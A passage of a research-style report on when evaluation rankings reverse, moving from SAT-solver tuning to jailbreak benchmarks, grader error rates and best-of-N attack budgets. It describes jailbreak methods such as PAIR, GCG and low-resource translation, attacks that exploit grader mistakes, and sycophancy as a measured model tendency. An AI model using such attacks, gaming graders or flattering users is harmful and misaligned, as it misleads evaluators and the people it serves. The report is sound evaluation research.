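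| 2013 crafted | 702 | Forl-nodrup, 135 → 98 | Clasp, 139 → 96 | 2 |
| 2013 random | 750 | Simpsat, 254 → 254 | Clasp, 261 → 250 | 6 |
| 2014 industrial | 906 | Minisat-HACK, 113 → 111 | Lingeling, 119 → 107 | 2 |
| 2014 crafted | 1,053 | Lingeling, 115 → 109 | Clasp, 211 → 102 | 5 |
| 2014 random | 750 | DCCASat+march-rw, 2 → 0 | Clasp, 18 → 0 | 2 |
| 2014 random, satisfiable only | 750 | CSCCSat2014, 5 → 8 | ProbSAT, 284 → 4 | 4 |

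The solver that led with default settings lost its lead after tuning every time, even when that lead was large. In the 2014 crafted track, Lingeling had 96 fewer timeouts than Clasp with default settings but seven more after tuning. Most of Clasp's gain came from N-Rooks, a family of chess-like placement problems, where its timeouts fell from 81 to zero. In one family of 250 problems, ProbSAT failed on every problem with default settings and solved them all after tuning, in under two seconds on average.

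The leads after tuning are much smaller. The winner beat the former leader by between zero and seven problems, always less than 1% of the track. (Clasp won the 2014 random track on average time, with 13 seconds to its rival's 21.) The most dramatic apparent reversal, in which the top three solvers on the 2013 random track changed places with the next three, depends on a handful of problems in one family. These six solvers started with between 254 and 261 timeouts each, and 250 of each solver's timeouts came from another family that none of them could solve before or after tuning. If a genuine reversal needs a stable order both before and after tuning, the challenge doesn't establish seven of them. It gives much stronger evidence that a big lead under default settings can disappear once everyone tunes.

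The first round also gave solvers unequal tuning budgets. The organisers ran the tuning tools once for each version of the parameter space that a solver's developers submitted. Most solvers therefore got two tuning runs per problem family, while Clasp got three and Lingeling four, and these two won all the 2013 tracks. Hutter and colleagues equalised the number of tuning runs in 2014. Clasp and Lingeling still won three of the four tracks, so the extra tuning probably doesn't explain their success.

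The time limit also affected the order. When Hutter and colleagues reran the 2014 industrial track with a limit of 5,000 seconds instead of 300, tuning no longer changed the ranking. Lingeling came first with or without it, although Minisat-HACK had done better at default settings under the short limit. Clasp, which had finished third after tuning, dropped to last of six. Part of this may be because the tools had tuned the solvers for short runs, and average running times had to break two ties. Even so, whether tuning changed the winner depended on the time limit, and the organisers had chosen 300 seconds partly to save computing time.

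Even when a solver's settings are fixed, its input can still be tuned. *On the Configuration of More and Less Expressive Logic Programs* (2022) follows the design of the challenge but tunes the formulas given to the solvers instead of the solvers' parameters. It suggests that comparisons may be better if each solver gets formulas configured for it.

### How automatic tuning fails

A tuning tool improves whatever the experimenter measures, which may differ from what the experimenter wants. Over-tuning produces settings that work well on the training problems but not on new ones. Eggensperger and colleagues reconstructed one case in which an earlier team had put the easier problems in the training set and the hard ones in the test set. Tuning made the SAT solver Lingeling faster on the training set, but the gains did not carry over to the test set. Among the tuned settings, the correlation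 between training and test scores was 0.15, so the training scores were almost no help in predicting which settings would do well on the test.

Over-tuning can also happen when all the problems come from one source. In the 2014 challenge, tuning made Clasp slightly worse on the LABS problem family, raising its timeouts from 87 to 93. The organisers later ran SMAC 32 times for ten days each. Training timeouts fell from 86 to 83, but test timeouts were still one higher than with the default. To find out why, they tried 100 random settings. About a fifth beat Clasp's default on N-Rooks, a family where tuning had worked very well, but none did on LABS. Among the best fifth of the random settings, training and test scores correlated at 0.98 on N-Rooks and 0.49 on LABS. A bigger tuning budget helps little when the default is already good and training scores are a poor guide to which settings are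 better.

Many solvers make random choices, and a tuning tool can over-tune to those as well. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned a solver on a single problem, so training and test differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the solver's random choices. Tuning with one fixed seed gave the best training score, but the advantage disappeared on new seeds.

A tuning tool may also select settings that trigger bugs, if the bugs improve the score. In 2012 Eggensperger's group tuned Glucose, a leading solver, and quickly found settings that seemed to beat the state of the art. With those settings, Glucose saved time by wrongly reporting that some satisfiable formulas had no solution. Researchers can guard against this by checking every answer during tuning and giving wrong answers the worst possible score.

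Mistakes in the surrounding code can decide a comparison between tuning tools. Another team had published a comparison in which SMAC did badly against a rival, GGA++. The team's code for running solvers under SMAC should have stopped each solver at its time limit, but it stopped only the shell that had launched the solver. The solvers kept running, sometimes for days, and slowed the machine down. A typo also made the code count every success on an unsatisfiable formula as a timeout, and about half of the formulas were unsatisfiable. Neither error affected GGA++. Hutter is one of SMAC's creators and had an interest in finding fault with this comparison, but the other team supplied the code, and its failure was easy to reproduce. When Eggensperger and colleagues repeated the first error on five machines, only one of the five finished on schedule. They recommend running every competitor through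 the same tested code.

### Do equal budgets favour algorithms with more parameters?

Equal tuning budgets may still be unfair if one algorithm has one parameter and another has 300. The tuning tool can adjust far more in the second algorithm, and those parameters reflect years of work by its developers.

The number of parameters poorly predicts how much an algorithm gains from tuning. ProbSAT, which improved most on a single problem family, has nine parameters. DCCASat+march-rw has one, and tuning made it at least four times faster on all three of its families. Riss-4.27 has 214 but didn't finish in the top three of any 2014 track. Hutter and colleagues found that solvers with many parameters tended to benefit from tuning, but that the benefit did not rise steadily with the number of parameters.

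The size of the tuning budget matters more. Without tuning, DCCASat+march-rw would have beaten Clasp in the 2014 random track, with two timeouts to Clasp's 18. Its single parameter soon settled, but Clasp has 75 parameters and needed nearly three hours of tuning before it improved at all on the family of instances that caused its timeouts. After two days, Clasp was ahead and still improving. No single budget is neutral, because increasing it shifts the advantage from the simple solver to the flexible one. Plotting performance against tuning time, as Hutter and colleagues did for these two solvers, shows where the order changes.

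Whether the flexible solver deserves its advantage depends on the claim. Somebody with thousands of similar problems and a weekend of computing time for tuning should want the solver that performs best after tuning, however many parameters it has. But a win after tuning is weaker evidence that the idea behind the solver is better, because exposing more parameters can also help a solver win. Developers responded to that incentive between the two rounds, increasing Lingeling's parameters from 241 to 323 and Riss's from 125 to 214.

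Johnson's rule of counting tuning time gives another check. In 2014, one tuning tool had a budget of eight processor-days, or about 690,000 seconds. On the family where ProbSAT's default failed completely, tuning saved at least 298 seconds per problem, so it would recover that time within about 2,300 problems. In 2013, tuning made Lingeling twenty times faster on an easy family of software-checking problems, but saved only about three seconds per problem. At that rate, it would take about 275,000 problems to recover the ten processor-days for one tool.

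## When can a change of detail reverse an order of safety scores?

Tuning changed the winner in every event of the solver challenge because it improved some solvers far more than others. Similarly, a new template, grader or budget can reverse an order of safety scores only if it affects the competitors unequally.

### Changes that keep the order

Let S(x, c) be the score of entry x under configuration c, where an entry may be a model, a red-teaming method or a detector. Suppose A ranks above B under c. If a new configuration adds the same amount to every score, A still ranks above B because the difference between their scores stays the same. The order also stays the same if each new score is g(S(x, c)) for a single increasing function g, meaning that a higher old score always gives a higher new one.

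A change reverses the order only if it helps B more than A, by more than A's original lead. If A leads by 0.10 and a new template adds 0.05 to A's score, the template must add more than 0.15 to B's to reverse the order. Statisticians call an uneven effect like this an interaction.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that leaderboards of AI agents rank models less reliably when a scaffold helps some models more than others. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect the ranking. Testing on more tasks doesn't remove the problem of uneven help. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability with unlimited tasks can rise only to V/(V + W/k), where V is the variance between models, W is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and k is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four.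 On the leaderboard data they analysed, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. These were capability tests, but the algebra is the same for safety tests.

The rule about increasing functions applies only to final scores. Evaluators usually grade each reply and then average the grades, and a change that keeps the grades in the same order can still reverse the order of the averages. Suppose model A answers every request partially, while model B refuses 45 requests in 100 and complies with the rest. AIR-BENCH Live grades a refusal 1, a partial answer 0.5 and full compliance 0, so A leads by 0.50 to 0.45. If a partial answer were graded 0.4 instead, B would lead by 0.45 to 0.40.

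Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, proved a similar result for surveys in which people choose from a few levels of happiness. If the distributions of two groups cross, some increasing rescaling reverses the order of their averages, and in large samples the distributions almost always cross. In the example they cross because A has fewer refusals and fewer full compliances than B. If A had at least as many refusals as B and no more full compliances, no increasing rescaling could put A behind B. Yes-or-no grades avoid the problem because rescaling them only stretches the scale, which keeps the averages in the same order.

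Changing the mix of test questions can also reverse a ranking. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, compare two small language models on a test of following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, and Mistral 7B on 80% and 45%. With equal numbers of each, Mistral leads by half a percentage point, but Llama leads once easy questions make up more than 53% of the test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) suggests calculating this crossing point. If it is close to the benchmark's actual mix, the ranking mostly reflects the choice of mix.

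### From three attempts to four

The number of attempts allowed per request can reverse an order even when the grader is perfect. Suppose attack A always succeeds on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 0.10 chance of success on every request, independently at each attempt. With one attempt per request, A scores 30% and B 10%. A stays at 30% with more attempts, but B fails N times in a row with probability 0.9^N, so it scores 27% with three attempts, 34% with four and 65% with ten. A weaker B would still overtake A, but later. With a 0.01 chance per attempt, it would do so at the 36th attempt.

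The averaging problem also arises when the number of attempts changes. N attempts turn a request's success chance p into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This function is increasing and is the same for both methods, but it raises small chances steeply and leaves 0 unchanged. The order after more attempts therefore depends on how each method's chances are spread across requests, which a one-attempt average doesn't show. A method is sure to keep its lead for any number of attempts if its chance is at least as high as its rival's on every request.

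Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They derive that, when N is large, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The exponent α is small when many requests have success chances close to zero. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share by 60% if α is 0.4, but by only 21% if α is 0.1. With enough attempts, the method with the larger α therefore breaks more requests, whatever the one-attempt scores. Feng and colleagues observed two real attacks switch rank within 15 attempts.

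In this respect α resembles an algorithm's growth rate, but researchers have to estimate it from data, and each estimate holds only for one combination of attack, model, grader and requests. Still, from 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points. It assumes that attempts are independent, so it wouldn't suit an attack that adapts to earlier failures.

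### Two quantities with one name

Neither three attempts nor four is the correct number for comparing methods A and B. Chouldechova and colleagues analyse such cases by treating an attack success rate as an estimate of a defined quantity, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate in a wider population of patients. The definition must specify which outputs count as success, what population of harmful requests the test represents, what the attacker may do, and how several attempts combine into one result.

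They argue that two success rates can support a claim about which method is better if the rates meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates are meant to measure are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its quantity.

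Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The reported success rates were 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. But generation exploitation drew 392 replies, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then got a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would try 392 of the strings GCG produced along the way. GCG might still have a lower success rate in that comparison, but the published gap isn't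 evidence for or against that.

To see how much of the gain came from repetition, they put the study's 100 requests to Llama 2 chat models again and drew 49 replies per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above it. As the temperature rose, the model behaved less like method A and more like method B.

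Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether repeating an unaltered request could work as well as elaborate attacks. An earlier study had given 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request, but the unaltered request only one. The new study sent each of the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, unaltered and at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Many of the requests were also mild (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), and 31% of the 160 had succeeded on this model in the earlier study's single unaltered try. Even so, a new attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 tries of the unaltered request.

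A comparison can be coherent even when the procedures differ. To compare the risk of toxic speech in English and French, for example, evaluators need one definition of toxic speech but different tests. Using identical procedures also doesn't guarantee that a comparison is valid. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both versions.

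Binette and Reiter use "rank reversal" more narrowly, to mean a measured order that contradicts the true one. If two configurations are meant to estimate the same quantity but give stable, opposite orders, at least one order must be a reversal in this sense. But both orders can be right when only the budget differs.

### Graders that err unevenly

Two graders with the same definition of success are trying to measure the same thing, so if they produce opposite orders, at least one order is wrong. Let t be an attack's true success rate, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of real successes it recognises) and f its false-positive rate (the share of failures it counts as successes). On average, the observed rate is

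s·t + f·(1 − t).

Suppose one method truly succeeds on 20% of requests and another on 40%, and the grader detects 90% of real successes for both. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.50 on the first method's outputs and 0.05 on the second's, the observed success rates are 58% and 39%, so the weaker method appears stronger. A false-positive rate of 0.50 is extreme, but any rate above about 0.26 on the first method's outputs would reverse the order.

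Equal error rates would preserve the order as long as the grader's true-positive rate, s, exceeds its false-positive rate, f. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) shows that the observed gap is then (s − f) times the true gap. With a false-positive rate of 0.50 for both methods, the observed rates would be 58% and 66%, so even a grader this poor would shrink the lead without reversing it.

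They therefore recommend choosing graders by s − f, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, because plain accuracy can mislead when violations are rare. In one of their cases, 8.3% of replies were violations. One grader caught 76% of them with a false-positive rate of 15%, and another caught 57% with a rate of 8%. The second was more accurate overall (90% against 85%), but it would preserve only 49% of a true gap between models, against 61% for the first. The advice assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model, so it doesn't protect against uneven errors.

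False positives distort measured rates most when true rates are low, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. Suppose two attacks succeed on 1% and 2% of requests, and the grader again recognises 90% of successes. If its false-positive rate is 5% on the first attack's outputs and 3% on the second's, the observed rates are 5.9% and 4.7%. The two-point gap in false-positive rates reverses the order, so outputs need especially careful grading when the differences between strong models, or between weak attacks, are small.

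A grader can be equally accurate on two systems but give them different scores because it makes different kinds of errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on both systems truly succeed 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks on the first and 30% on the second as successes.

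They also give reasons to expect uneven grading errors in practice. The developers of one attack noticed that their graders often marked a safe kind of reply peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful. Attacks that add nonsense strings to a request may make a model give confused replies that a grader counts as compliance. In one published table, the order of two Claude models reversed when a language model replaced a rule-based grader.

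Random errors seem much less likely to change rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) ran 1,000 simulations that flipped grades at random, at rates based on how often graders had disagreed. The model rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which the reversals above require.

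If evaluators know the error rates, they can undo the distortion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, t = (observed rate − f)/(s − f), where t is the true rate. For the weaker method above, this gives (0.58 − 0.50)/0.40, or 20%. Estimating s and f requires a sample of outputs that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one sample for every model assumes the grader has the same error rates on all of them, which is the assumption in doubt. The correction also magnifies other errors when s − f is small. Here s − f is 0.40, so an error of two percentage points in the observed rate becomes five in the corrected rate.

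Adding graders can fix uneven grading in a way that adding requests does not. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments that nine language models made on general chat benchmarks. When one judge scores replies from 0 to 5, its bias towards particular systems remains however many questions those systems answer. On the MT-Bench questions, with judges drawn from the six current models, reliability levelled off just below 0.8 with one judge, and it took five to exceed 0.8. Judges from the same model family agreed with each other more than with judges from other families, so a panel from one family is less independent than its size suggests.

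Changing the protocol helped more. When judges picked the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986. This introduced a different bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so evaluators need to run each pair in both orders.

### Bounds and tendencies

Algorithm researchers can treat a measured running time as an upper bound on the time an algorithm needs, and this advantage partly carries over to safety evaluation. The rewritten Simple Grid finished a tick in 0.095 seconds, so the algorithm needs no more than that for the same workload on the same machine. A slower implementation doesn't contradict this, and a faster one would only lower the bound. Better tuning therefore brings the measurement closer to what the algorithm can do.

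A correctly graded attack gives a bound in the other direction. If one team gets the library chatbot to name Dr Harrow, the chatbot can leak the ending, even if another team fails a hundred times. Apart from chance, an attack's measured success rate is a lower bound on what a better-tuned version could achieve. Likewise, a capability score is a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation.

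But two lower bounds don't establish an order. If two methods have success rates of 0.65 and 0.40, the second might still reach 0.80 after another week of work, and only an upper bound on it would rule that out. Researchers can sometimes prove an equivalent limit for an algorithm, as Gan and Tao did for DBSCAN. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't provide upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as possible.

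Evaluators still have to decide when to stop trying to raise a score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that some way of improving a score will always remain, and sets the target at about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. This defines how much effort is enough, although the amount is hard to estimate. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a score published without an account of the elicitation as a claim about a testing configuration.

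The lower bound also depends on correct grading and on a fair test of the tuned attack. Tuning can exploit a grader's false positives, just as it exploited a bug in the solver Glucose. It can also select a setting that scored well by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 prompt templates, each with a true success rate of 40%, on separate samples of 100 requests. The best of the 20 will score about 49% on average, so the team needs to test it again on fresh requests.

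Some safety scores measure a model's tendencies, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so they aren't bounds. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call these tendencies propensities. More capability helps on a task or at least does no harm, but both too much and too little of a propensity can cause failure. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Their formula for the chance of success therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band of suitable values in between. As the band's upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities.

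In experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, prompts shifted models in either direction on propensities such as risk aversion, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends using system prompts to do this on a scale from −3 to +3. Sycophancy wasn't among the four propensities tested, but an evaluator could presumably raise it with one prompt and lower it with another. Tuning the prompt to get the highest score would again give a lower bound on how sycophantic the model can become. It wouldn't help measure how sycophantic the model is with ordinary users, which requires a representative sample of the prompts and users the model will encounter.

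Suppose model X endorses 30% of users' false statements under a neutral system prompt and 40% under an encouraging one, while model Y endorses 20% and 70%. Neither prompt is better tuned than the other. Y is less sycophantic overall if encouraging prompts make up less than a quarter of actual use, and X is less sycophantic if they make up more.

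## Does the order of red-teaming methods survive a change of grader or budget?

In theory, uneven grading errors or unequal budgets can reverse a ranking of attack methods. Nguyen and colleagues found both kinds of reversal in experiments from October 2026, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They ran each attack with the same 50 harmful requests on three small models with downloadable weights (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), for a total of 150 cases per attack.

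### Three graders, one set of attacks

Nguyen and colleagues graded the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each reply a risk score and counts scores above 0.5 as successes. The third grader, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a grader published in 2024. It gives refusals zero and scores other replies on how specific and convincing they are, again with a threshold of 0.5.

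The table gives the percentage of the 150 cases that each grader counted as successful, with ranks in brackets.

| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 (1) | 62.7 (1) | 2.7 (8) |
| Refinement by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3 (2) | 46.0 (2) | 20.7 (6) |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0 (3) | 15.3 (4) | 22.7 (5) |
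| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0 (4=) | 0.0 (8) | 37.3 (2) |
| Search for a suffix (GCG) | 66.0 (4=) | 21.3 (3) | 26.7 (4) |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3 (6) | 6.7 (5=) | 36.7 (3) |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0 (7) | 6.7 (5=) | 52.7 (1) |
| Example answers (ICA) | 14.0 (8) | 1.3 (7) | 15.3 (7) |

Translation into low-resource languages, which have little text for training models, ranks first under keyword matching and last under the model grader. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies chosen for grading and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, but it should score badly for specificity because it contains no useful information.

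The rest of the order changes too. Leaving out one tie, 20 of the 27 pairs of attacks swap places between keyword matching and the model grader. Some of these swaps mean little. For example, genetic search beat persuasion by two cases out of 150 under keyword matching, which could easily be chance. But translation beat persuasion by 34 percentage points under keyword matching and lost to it by 50 under the model grader, and chance can't plausibly explain either gap.

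The three graders differ in more than strictness. The classifier's ranking of the attacks correlates positively with the ranking from keyword matching (rank correlation 0.77) and negatively with the model grader's (−0.55). The fictional-scenario attack ranks second under the model grader but has no successes under the classifier.

The order of the models, by contrast, was the same under every grader when results were averaged over the eight attacks. Vicuna was the most vulnerable, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2, with rates of 87%, 74% and 45% under keyword matching and 47%, 23% and 10% under the model grader. Averaging probably helped, because single attacks gave less stable orders. With PAIR alone, Llama 2 was the most vulnerable of the three under the classifier, at 60%, compared with 44% for Vicuna and 34% for Qwen3. Under the model grader it was the least vulnerable, at 8%, compared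 with 34% for Vicuna and 20% for Qwen3.

This is a small experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance. They ran it once, so how much the rates vary between runs is unknown. They also didn't validate the model grader, and the original accuracy checks on StrongREJECT used a different model. The grader isn't fully independent of the attacks, because Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack. This may have helped that attack to first place, although the same model also guided PAIR, which came sixth. The attacks also had different budgets, from one to 25 replies per request. These problems mostly affect which order is right, so the table is unsuitable for choosing an attack. They matter much less for whether the order changed, because the graders scored output from the same runs.

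### Which grader agrees with people?

Researchers have had good reason to distrust keyword matching since 2024. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into one low-resource language succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, but they got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. They suspected that many reported success rates had the same flaw, because graders checked whether a model had refused and not whether it had said anything useful.

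To test this, the study had five hired labelers label 1,361 replies from four models and 17 attacks, and took the median label as the truth. It then ranked the attacks on one of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, once by the human labels and once by each automatic grader, and compared the orders.

Keyword matching had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human order, so on this model its order was somewhat worse than a random one. Four graders that prompt a language model for a verdict did little better, with correlations between −0.29 and 0.25. The HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful behaviour, reached 0.82, and the two versions of StrongREJECT reached 0.85 and 0.90. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, so they had an interest in this result, but the HarmBench classifier, which another group built, did nearly as well.

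A grader that made only random mistakes would have a correlation near zero, so a negative correlation needs explaining. Souly and colleagues proposed that attacks that overcome refusals also tend to make the model less capable. They tested this by applying 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so an attack can affect only the quality of its answers. The attacks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The same pattern appeared when they applied the attacks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. A grader that checks only for refusals therefore gives high scores to some attacks that make the model's answers worse.

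This evidence suggests that the model grader in the 2026 experiment is much more likely than keyword matching to be right about translation. But even the better graders have done badly on a harder test.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four graders: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The study put 100 requests to four models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using five methods: asking directly, GCG, a variant of GCG that uses a grader's scores to guide its search, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered copies of a request. People scored the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 upwards counted as harmful.

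The paper's main test used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders were not much better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. When the experimenters asked the models directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

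Changing the threshold for harm would not have made the graders reliable. A standard measure that doesn't depend on the threshold is the chance that a grader scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, that chance was 64% for replies to GCG and 48% for replies to the GCG variant guided by a grader. An attack that learns from a grader's scores may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

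Using four graders helped less than one might hope. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and when three misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too.

People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, rightly or wrongly, as harmful, so these figures don't show that graders are right only half the time in ordinary use. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal that any grader would recognise. Leaving those out saved money, but it also removed the easy cases.

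Human labellers appear to have agreed with only about one in five of StrongREJECT's flags. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so the percentages appear to be swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that labels became rarer as the scores rose from 1 to 5, which means the two harmless scores must cover at least 40% of the replies. A strict human standard doesn't explain the disagreement, since the labellers counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

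A grader can have a high overall accuracy and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Suppose it grades 1,000 replies and flags 50 as harmful, of which 11 really are. If it misses no harmful replies, it is right about 961 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 96%. But 39 of the 50 successes counted in the attack success rate are false.

This helps to reconcile *A Coin Flip for Safety* with more favourable results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and checks whether the reply answers them. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT scored 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier, which did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, scored 88.3% on the first set. The order of the graders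 was broadly the same on both sets. Each set came from a team that had also proposed one of the graders, but JADES was the best on the rival team's set as well as its own team's.

The second set contains no refusals, which makes it more like the replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Only 73 of its 330 replies were successful attacks, so a grader that labeled every reply a failure would have scored 78%. One of the weaker graders, from the JailbreakBench benchmark, scored 85.5%, but only 65% of the replies it labeled successful were successful attacks. StrongREJECT did much better on this set than in the other study. The two studies used different versions of it, and Mu didn't select replies by whether StrongREJECT had flagged them.

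*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares graders with human labels on a smaller scale. The HarmBench classifier came first and a GPT-4 grader second both with and without defences around the model, with accuracies of 81% to 90%. The two weaker graders swapped places between the two settings.

For anyone comparing attacks, the accuracy on flagged replies matters most, especially if it differs between attacks.

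### Orders that mostly held

Rankings are more stable when researchers grade without keyword matching. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on up to five models and graded the replies with two keyword methods and four language-model graders. One keyword method almost completely reversed the order of the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. The researchers report that the four language-model graders ranked the attacks broadly consistently.

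Their scores partly support this. All four language-model graders ranked the same two attacks in the top two, and these attacks led the others by a wide margin under most of the graders. There are still large reversals lower in the ranking. The table compares PAIR with GPTFuzzer, an attack that automatically varies existing jailbreak prompts.

| Grader | GPTFuzzer | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GuidedEval | 20.0 | 14.6 |
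| StrongREJECT | 35.9 | 57.2 |
| Ten-point scale | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| HarmBench | 47.7 | 29.9 |

PAIR leads by 21 points under StrongREJECT and trails by 18 under HarmBench. Each score averages results from five models and about 200 requests per model, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. StrongREJECT and HarmBench are the two graders that matched human rankings best in 2024. Huang and colleagues noticed that replies to PAIR often contain safety disclaimers or an educational framing, which can lead a grader to classify them as harmless. Scores from graders that treat disclaimers differently will differ more for PAIR than for other attacks.

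GuidedEval, the paper's own grader, checks whether a reply contains specific information that an attacker would need for that request. Under this much stricter test, no attack had an average success rate above about 30%, although the original publications had reported over 90% for some of them. Three different grading models also agreed more closely when they used GuidedEval, and in a sample of 700 replies its verdicts matched those of two experts about as often as the experts matched each other. But a team that adopts GuidedEval also adopts its definition of success, which would give little credit to a harmful reply that left out the listed items.

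Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared StrongREJECT and HarmBench on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 requests, and graded 5,269,564 replies with both. Success rates were consistently lower under StrongREJECT, as they expected from its stricter definition. But the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

Differences of that size are large compared with the typical lead of one attack over another. Under the model grader in the 2026 experiment, only 22 percentage points separated the second-placed attack from the seventh. Beyer and colleagues warn that such inconsistencies can change rankings, but they don't report how many attacks swapped places. They had no human labels for these replies, so the comparison can't show which grader was wrong when the two disagreed. Some of their attack runs failed to finish,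 but this matters less than usual because both graders judged the same output.

Beyer and colleagues give one example in which human grading kept the order of two models but removed most of the lead. OpenAI had compared its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Beyer and colleagues estimate from a published chart that the automatic grader judged o1 safe on 87.5% of requests and Claude on 78.9%. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. When people graded the replies, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The automatic grader had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more.

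*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) studied how different kinds of images accompanying a request affect whether a model complies. A person labelled 250 replies, and replacing the grader's verdicts with these labels reversed none of the main orderings. One reported ordering also held when the success threshold was changed from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7.

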